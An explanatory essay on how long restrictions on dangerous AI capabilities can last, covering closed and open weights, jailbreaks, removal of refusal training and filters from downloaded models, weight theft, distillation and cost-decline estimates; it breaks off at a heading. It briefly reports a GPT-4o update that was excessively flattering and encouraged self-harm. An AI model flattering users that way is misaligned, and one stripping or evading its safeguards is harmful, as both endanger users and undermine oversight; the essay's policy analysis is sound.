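# How long restrictions on access to dangerous AI capabilities can last

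## What it means to restrict access to an AI capability

Restricting access to an AI capability means controlling who can use an AI model to do a particular thing. The capabilities at issue could help people do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a dangerous virus. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep them on computers they control, so customers can send requests and get answers but never get a copy of the model. Meanwhile, other developers train models of similar ability, some of them publish theirs for anyone to download, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls. Restrictions therefore tend to work for a limited time, and their value depends on how long they last and what people do in the meantime.

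### Weights, training and inference

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, a developer runs it on an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Both take computation, or "compute", but training takes far more. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough compute for inference.

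This is why the main distinction in the field is who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an interface the developer controls, either an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. People usually modify them by fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on chosen examples. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Meta, for instance, publishes the weights of its Llama models but not the training code, and its licence limits what users may do.

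### Forms of restriction

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still choose how much access to give. It can withhold the model entirely, as Google did with Flamingo. It can admit only users whose identity and intended use it has checked. Or it can offer the public an interface and rely on safeguards to limit misuse. Safeguards include training the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training), filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring how customers behave, and banning accounts.

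Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, has combined vetted and public access. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In June it opened a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. When a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model itself, the system passes the request to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos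 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

So the company was restricting particular capabilities of a model while selling the rest to everyone. The arrangement was still in place in December 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two newer models built the same way, with verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for the fuller version.

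Safeguards on a public interface are imperfect. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. It aimed to ensure that each jailbreak would either have a narrow effect or take a lot of resources to produce, and to watch usage closely enough to shut down the ones that worked. This approach makes misuse harder to carry out and easier to notice, but it promises less than keeping a capability away from everyone who would misuse it.

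Governments can impose restrictions too. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again later that month, and that Fable 5 was available worldwide by July 1, less than three weeks after the order. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

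### Why publishing weights cannot be undone

A developer cannot withdraw a model from use once its weights are public. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face when they wrote, and OpenAI could not recall any of those copies.

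Hosting sites can take down a downloadable model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still run a saved copy or find one posted elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can fix a model it hosts for all users at once, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can ignore the new version.

Most safeguards are also lost once people can run their own copy of a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update its safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. These measures all depend on requests passing through the company's computers, and requests to a private copy do not. A developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can turn them off. Refusal training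 is part of the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release is filtering hazardous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological hazards, but also one in which it was ineffective on gpt-oss. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Beyond filtering, control depends mainly on the platforms that distribute models and the firms that build products on them, according to *Frontier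 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

Permanence is also one reason people like open weights. AISI notes that they give users a base that no provider can change or withdraw, and that users can run them without sending data to anyone. Researchers can study them directly, and small organisations can adapt them to languages and tasks that large companies neglect.

### How exclusivity ends

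The exclusivity window is the time from a capability's first appearance in a developer's model until others can get it without that developer's permission. Three events may end it, and they can happen months or years apart.

Another developer may match the capability. People can then get it without the first developer's permission, but if the new model is also closed, an attacker still has to get past one developer's safeguards. Anthropic cited this kind of match when it objected to the June order, saying that the demonstration behind the order showed a level of capability widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that was right, suspending Fable 5 withheld very little that people could not get elsewhere.

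The weights of the original model, or of a rival that has caught up, may become public. People can then use the capability without going through an interface that someone else controls. Researchers track this through the lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a score on some test and an open-weight model matching it. The lag is only an approximate measure, since two models with equal scores may differ in what they can do for an attacker.

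The capability may also become cheap enough for a small group to use. Published weights are of little help to people who cannot afford the hardware to run them, so the price of inference compute matters. The price of training compute, the computation used to create a model, matters too, because a group that can afford enough of it doesn't need anyone else's weights. Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper as chips improve and as algorithmic efficiency (the performance gained from a given amount of training compute) rises. The policy researcher Helen Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that often only a couple of years pass between when a task needs a world-class computing cluster and when it runs on a high-end gaming chip.

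How long a restriction works depends on whom it is meant to stop. A rival state can pay for hardware and engineers, so a restriction may stop working against it when its own developers catch up. A terrorist cell probably has to wait until model weights are public and prices are low.

The capability can reach other hands by several routes:

- Another developer can train a model independently, which more and more of them can afford to do as costs fall.
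- A developer that has the capability can release its weights openly.
- Through distillation, a developer can train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), without ever seeing the teacher's weights.
- A customer, partner or reseller can leak access, letting outsiders use a model that stays on the developer's computers.
- An intruder or a dishonest employee can steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

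Leaked access is the easiest of these to reverse, because the developer can close the account once it notices. Independent training is the hardest for the original developer to prevent, since it requires nothing from that developer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI systems hinders good uses as well as bad ones, and becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows.

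### Frontier targets, fixed-capability targets and the adaptation buffer

A restriction's aim determines whether the end of exclusivity counts as a failure. Toner distinguishes two kinds of aim. A frontier target concerns only the most capable models at any moment, while a fixed-capability target aims to keep a given level of capability from spreading, however cheap it becomes.

Toner's example is export controls on advanced chips. If the purpose is to limit how many players can build the giant clusters that train frontier models, which may hold hundreds of thousands of leading chips, controls have a realistic chance of working, because the clusters are few and frontier training keeps requiring larger ones. If the purpose is to stop a novice from getting AI help to hack the US power grid, controls will eventually fail. The level of AI ability needed for that attack does not rise just because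 better models appear, and the cost of reaching it drops every year. Eventually the controls would have to stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, which they cannot do. Most worries about misuse by small groups resemble the power grid case, which is why Toner considers indefinite nonproliferation the wrong goal for them.

Toner proposes treating the exclusivity window as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare its defences. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) had earlier described a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Toner's buffer can start earlier, once a capability is clearly forecast, so it can be lengthened by forecasting sooner as well as by delaying wide availability.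 She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of giving such help. Preparation need not wait for a finished model, though a wrong forecast could misdirect the effort.

### Delay and the vulnerable world hypothesis

For some capabilities, even a long delay might not be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from carrying out illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that some people would destroy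 civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The version relevant to AI access is what he calls "easy nukes", in which a technology becomes so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with such motives could devastate civilisation. Delay has some value even then, because protective technology may arrive first, and screening specialists can reduce the risk while only they can use the dangerous technology. But Bostrom argues that secrecy is at best a temporary measure, because others can rediscover what one group conceals, and that delay alone does not solve a vulnerability that persists because protection is much harder to develop than destruction. If a defence is five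 years away, a six-year restriction may prevent the catastrophe, while a two-year restriction leaves three years of exposure. If no defence is coming, both only postpone the danger, unless governments use the time to become far better at stopping the few people who would act.

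## Models of how capabilities spread as costs fall

A developer that wants a restricted capability can train its own model, without anyone's permission, as soon as it can afford to. Pilz and colleagues built a simple formal model of how training becomes affordable, first for the richest developers and then for poorer ones. Later work relaxes several of the formal model's assumptions, and some of these changes alter how long developers must wait by years.

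### From money to performance

Money turns into AI performance in two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars in training and gets a compute budget *b*, a number of computational operations. The price-performance of hardware, H, determines how many operations the money buys:

*b* = H(*i*)

The developer then uses those operations to train a model with performance *p*. Algorithmic efficiency, A, determines how good the model is, provided the developer has enough data:

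*p* = A(*b*)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money alone:

*p* = A(H(*i*))

As chip designers improve H and AI researchers improve A, the combined function improves too. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance then falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which is called the performance effect.

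Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. A capability is something the AI model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and the formal model assumes that it appears once performance passes a threshold. Pilz and colleagues follow one capability, X, through three groups with constant budgets: a large investor, a company that spends moderately, and an individual. At the start, none of them can reach X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. The same improvements also keep raising the large investor's performance, so by the time the individual has X, the investor may have found a further capability, Y.

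This is why leaders can continue to discover capabilities first yet fail to keep any of them to themselves. It also supports Toner's view that frontier targets are more realistic than fixed-capability ones.

Leading developers won't always be the first to reach a dangerous capability, or know when they are. A developer may release a model before anyone notices what it can do, which leaves less time before the capability spreads. Some dangerous capabilities may also come from small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI developed in the same year.

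### How long a smaller group waits

The formal model leaves open how fast costs fall, but assuming a constant rate makes the wait easy to calculate. Suppose the cost of reaching a capability falls by a factor *g* every year. A capability that costs K dollars today will cost K/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. A group with B dollars can afford it when K/*g*ᵗ = B, so the wait is

*t* = ln(K/B) / ln(*g*)

In an example with invented figures, a capability costs $500 million and a group has $5 million, so the cost must fall a hundredfold before the group can afford it. That takes ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years, if the cost falls threefold a year, and two years if it falls tenfold a year.

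| Group's budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $5 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $500,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Limited funds delay a group's access less than one might expect. At the slower rate, a group with a tenth of the money waits only 2.1 years longer, because each year of progress cuts the cost by the same proportion.

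The factor *g* is hardware progress multiplied by algorithmic progress. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) use earlier measurements of 1.36 a year for hardware and 2.8 for algorithms. These multiply to about 3.8, which gives a hundredfold wait of 3.4 years. On those figures, the wait would grow to 4.5 years if the group could not get better chips, and to 15 years if it could not get better algorithms. Algorithms are much harder to withhold, because they are ideas that other people can also come up with.

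Under the formula, the window also lengthens when leaders spend more, because they get the capability earlier. In the illustration, a leader willing to pay $5 billion could have had it about two years before the cost fell to $500 million, making the window 6.3 years instead of 4.2. The small group would still get the capability on the same date, so the extra time helps only if someone uses it to prepare.

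Fogelson and colleagues estimate that frontier investment in training compute grows about threefold a year, and that a developer on a fixed budget therefore follows the same path at 0.55 times the frontier's speed. At these rates, each further year of frontier growth adds about ten months to that developer's wait for the capabilities the frontier has just reached.

### Several routes at once

The formal model covers only groups that train their own models. Groups can also gain a capability by other routes, such as published or stolen weights, so the exclusivity window ends when the first route opens.

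Suppose the group in the illustration could train the model itself in 4.2 years, buy stolen weights in three, or download an open-weight equivalent in one. The window is then one year. Export controls that doubled the training time to 8.4 years would not lengthen it. Persuading open-weight developers to hold back for five years would lengthen it by two years, because the group could buy the stolen weights after three.

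That arithmetic treats the dates as known. If they are uncertain, closing a slower route lengthens the average window a little, because that route would sometimes have opened first. For example, if an open release and a theft are independent, and each is as likely to happen in any month as in any other, with an average wait of one year for the release and four for the theft, the average window is 0.8 years. Preventing theft altogether would add about ten weeks.

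Cheaper training also makes publication and theft more likely, because more developers can build a model with the capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that open-weight developers have often replicated the abilities of expensive closed models in less than a year. That is far shorter than the waits in the table, which suggests that most people gain access to a capability when a well-funded developer publishes a model that has it, long before they could afford to train one themselves.

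A developer can combine sources too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following AI power, and adds two contributions to the follower's progress:

follower's progress per month = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term is diffusion, the transfer of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month. Both sources contribute to the same effort, so cutting either one slows the follower, and the fastest-route rule does not apply here.

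Diffusion also contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower has to make the remaining progress mostly through its own research. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Both figures are assumptions taken from a published scenario. Under these assumptions, diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

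This makes an observed lag a poor guide to how long a capability would stay exclusive under other conditions. A leader that keeps advancing maintains a wide gap, so more knowledge flows to the follower and the leader's old capabilities spread sooner. If the leader stopped advancing or kept its knowledge from getting out, the follower would take longer to reach the same level, but the advantage would shrink with time. In Gan's example, both powers pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, and a follower that secretly resumed work after two years would catch up in under six months.

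### Unequal access to better algorithms

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, then question that assumption. Leading developers had become reluctant to publish, so their methods spread through leaks, employees who changed jobs, and researchers who found the same methods independently. Some of these developers also design their own chips.

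Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much progress comes from proprietary methods, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Over that period, major developers needed less and less compute to reach a modest score on a broad test. Methods particular to one company contributed about as much to this reduction as methods shared across the field. A newcomer with only the shared methods would therefore see costs fall more slowly than these developers did, and the researchers conclude that diffusion may be slower than people often assume. At the frontier, however, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance, so a rival with enough chips would not need many of the leader's proprietary methods.

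The result for small models is complicated by the method, which counts only the compute used to train each model. A developer that trained a small model on the outputs of a large one would look very efficient, even though somebody had paid for the large one. The researchers include such "teacher models" among a company's possible advantages.

Even when everyone can read the same papers, developers with little compute may benefit less from them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but most of the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together improved it less than tenfold. They propose that a few innovations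 help more as training runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold, while the gain for small runs of 10¹⁶ operations could be only 20-fold.

A 20-fold gain over 11 years is a factor of about 1.3 a year. With hardware improving by a factor of 1.36 a year, a hundredfold fall in cost would take eight years instead of 3.4. However, hardly anyone trains with as few as 10¹⁶ operations, which cost ten cents at a 2021 price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price, the group with $5 million could buy 5 × 10²³ operations, well above the 1.3 × 10²² that the researchers use for 2023, so it would get most of the benefit of the large-scale innovations.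 The finding matters more for a hobbyist with $1,000. The finding also rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and it leaves out innovations after 2023.

A lack of data can also hold a group back. Predicting performance from compute assumes that the developer has enough training data, but in specialised fields one organisation may own most of the good data. A capability that depended on unpublished laboratory results would spread later than compute prices imply. Better algorithms reduce this obstacle over time because they also lower the amount of data needed to reach a given level of performance.

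### Ceilings on performance

A leading developer stays ahead only while performance can still improve. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra investment since then has barely improved them. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a ceiling weakens the performance effect but not the access effect, so smaller developers catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general may be heading the same way. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its investment about 3.6-fold every year. Their measure is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. It falls with compute C according to

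loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so the absolute gains shrink. The rich developer pulls ahead at first, but later it makes tiny improvements while the poor one, helped by better chips and algorithms, still makes large ones. The gap peaks after a little over three years using the researchers' figures, or after about ten using an older estimate of how loss falls with compute. They call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which rules can be aimed at a few organisations, and warn that those organisations could also use it to accumulate power.

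Whether the gap really closes depends on what one measures. Fogelson and colleagues, some of whom wrote the earlier paper, call a metric "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually goes to zero and "mighty" if it does not. Formally, let the richer developer's effective compute grow by a factor *b* each year and the poorer one's by a smaller factor *a*, both above 1. A metric P is meek if, for every such pair and any starting compute C,

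P(*b*ᵗC) − P(*a*ᵗC) → 0 as *t* → ∞

Every metric with a maximum is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. Under some conditions on how smoothly it grows, a metric with no maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly. Two measures can therefore give different results for the same two models. The gap in success on one-hour tasks closes, because success cannot exceed 100%, but the gap in the length of task that a model can complete half the time persists, because that length has no maximum and grows much faster than log log C.

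Many dangerous capabilities resemble the one-hour task. If the harm depends on whether a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a better model adds little once one can do this. Developers on fixed budgets will eventually build such a model, and limits on their compute only delay it. Whoever spends most may keep an advantage in other respects, such as how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, and how well the attack adapts to active defenders.

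The theorem describes the very long run and doesn't predict when convergence will happen. Gaps on bounded metrics widen before they narrow, and convergence could take decades. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are also unsure whether their result carries over to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because those models are no longer just approaching the limit of how well human text can be predicted.

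### Defending with a better model

While the leading developer stays ahead, its model is stronger than those available to most people who might misuse an older capability. Pilz and colleagues consider whether the developer could use that model to protect everyone else. This is plausible in cybersecurity, because a stronger model can search software for vulnerabilities before weaker models find them. Even if models reached a performance ceiling, a rich developer could run many more copies than an attacker.

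In biology the lead may be worth much less, because being better at designing toxins does not mean being better at curing their effects. Someone with a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker one. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about computer security, where finding vulnerabilities and producing patches are separate skills, so knowing that a capability will spread is not enough to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

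The size of the defenders' lead also matters, and it is largest against individuals and smallest against states or careless companies that train models close to the frontier. Defenders may also need powers that people are reluctant to give them. A system that responds to intrusions in real time needs access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

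Where a better model cannot protect people, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling the other things an attacker needs. A laboratory that screens DNA orders can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whichever model the customer used, even after the model's weights are public.

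## Measurements of the falling cost of training

How long a poorer developer waits for a capability depends largely on *g*, the factor by which the cost of reaching it falls each year. Researchers measure *g* by estimating separately how much computation a dollar buys and how much computation training requires. They know the first fairly well, but estimates of the second are so uncertain that a hundredfold fall in cost could take one year or four.

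### Early figures

The cost of training an image classifier to the same accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 each year. Pilz and colleagues cite separate measurements of progress in hardware and algorithms. The price-performance of chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years, and the compute needed to reach that accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, these rates imply a fourfold gain from hardware and a fortyfold gain from algorithms, which multiply to 160-fold, close to the actual 200-fold fall in cost.

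The cost of training language models fell in a similar way. OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

Hardware has improved at a steady rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, slightly above the 1.36-fold that Fogelson and colleagues use. At 1.5-fold a year, the cost of training would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold if algorithms did not improve.

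### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers have to measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They collect models whose release dates, training compute and test scores they know or can estimate, then work out how much less compute the newer models needed to reach the same performance.

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute to date, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures "catch-up" progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level that someone has already reached, which is the kind of progress that ends exclusivity. The median line gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average using subjective weights gives 60-fold. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version thought the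 method was unreliable because the individual lines ranged from 1.15-fold to over 19,000-fold a year. The critic also objected to mixing cases where followers caught up with Grok or Llama with cases where they caught up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, later models will look very efficient by comparison.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. The best-known study of this kind covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, by the study's central estimate, developers needed half as much compute to reach the same performance after 8.4 months, which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for this halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

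Extending such a study to recent models is difficult because they soon get nearly everything right on older tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best fitted

score = σ(α(C − D))

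where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that overlap with both. Next, they related capability to training compute F:

C = *k* log F + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from families of models, each trained by one developer in the same way at several sizes. The estimate of Δ*b*, the yearly rise in *b*, comes from leading models. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The central estimates are 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which give about a sixfold fall per year.

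This result depends heavily on *k*, and only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. One family implied a fourfold fall each year and another a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the estimates ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 per year. The calculation also assumes that algorithms improve equally for small and large training runs.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal 2026 review from Epoch AI, the research organisation that also worked on the Rosetta Stone estimate, puts the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the further training a model gets after its main round of training on text (pretraining). The review's author says his guess might change from one day to the next. He also describes a serious criticism of the study of 231 models, which he helped to write.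 The study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time, and correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

With hardware improving 1.5-fold a year, the estimates imply these waits for a hundredfold fall in cost:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait at central estimate | Wait across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 3.3 years | 2.0 to 4.6 years |
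| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.1 years | 1.1 to 11 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.7 years | 1.1 to 4.2 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, forecast for the next year | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.4 years | 0.8 to 4.2 years |

The newer estimates are higher, partly because some include post-training and all cover the years when reasoning models appeared. Even the slower rates are a problem for rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as dangerous models came to need less compute.

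### What a small developer gains

Most of these rates describe models from well-funded developers, and a small group's costs may fall more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, so a developer can appear to be discovering better algorithms when it is only using more compute. They illustrate this with a series of modern models of the same design, each trained with more compute than the previous year's. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to the older design that transformers replaced, but remains only twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A group that trained with the same small amount of compute every year would get none of that 63% annual gain.

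Better data may help small groups more. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes training small models with combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then testing them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. If hardware also improves 1.5-fold a year, the cost would fall a hundredfold in 4.4 years.

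That is probably a better guide than the frontier estimates to what a hobbyist gets from published work. But a run of 10¹⁹ operations costs only about $100 at the 2021 price used earlier, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can learn from messier text. The experiment also leaves out post-training.

Published training costs can also mislead because they often cover only the final run. The $4.6 million figure for GPT-3, for example, covered cloud computing but not salaries or failed experiments. Similarly, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because a student model's compute total doesn't include the compute used for its teacher model.

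Data can be a large expense too. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) puts the yearly revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from big AI laboratories. A follower can avoid some of these costs by skipping experiments whose results others have published and downloading data that others have cleaned. It still needs engineers who can make a large run work, and some of its own runs will fail.

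Meanwhile, the newest models cost more and more. The largest training runs have used about five times more compute each year, according to Bengio and colleagues, far outpacing the fall in hardware prices. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Most developers can't afford to build frontier models at these costs, but the access effect still brings older capabilities within their reach.

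### OpenAI's loss record

Almost all of this evidence comes from outside the leading laboratories, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Log-perplexity is the usual measure of pretraining loss, and lower values are better. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

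OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the models gave to the correct next fragment of code therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

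The evaluation organisation METR noticed that pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to loss by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss can fall because a developer finds better algorithms, improves its data or pays for a bigger run, but only the first two make a given level of performance cheaper. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute, which Raschka would like to see, so it doesn't establish that training costs are falling seven times faster.

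In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives another, fairly ordinary explanation for the bend, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research to a model that appeared around March 2026. On this account, the slow years and the fast months are part of one delayed trend, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from the fast months.

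Part of the bend in OpenAI's perplexity figures may come from how they were measured. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into fragments, which affects the average. Two broader indices of capability show no matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a follow-up note of December 5, tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs. The record is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about how soon anyone else can afford the result.

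### Gains that stay inside one laboratory

A saving that only one laboratory knows about lengthens the exclusivity window at first, because the laboratory reaches new capabilities sooner and the saving does not lower anyone else's costs. If the laboratory learned to train with a tenth of the compute while other developers' costs fell 4.5-fold a year, it would reach its next capability about a year and a half earlier on the same budget.

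If the method then leaks, rivals' costs immediately fall tenfold, and their remaining wait shrinks by up to a year and a half. This cancels the laboratory's extra period of exclusivity over the new capability. The laboratory also loses exclusivity over its earlier capabilities sooner than if it had never found the method.

Laboratories try to keep such gains secret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

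*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a hint about how long these advantages last. The rate of progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have benefited from the same kind of training at different times. If so, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of an approach whose existence was public from the start. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to help from AI coding agents, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly training methods spread between companies.

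### Post-training

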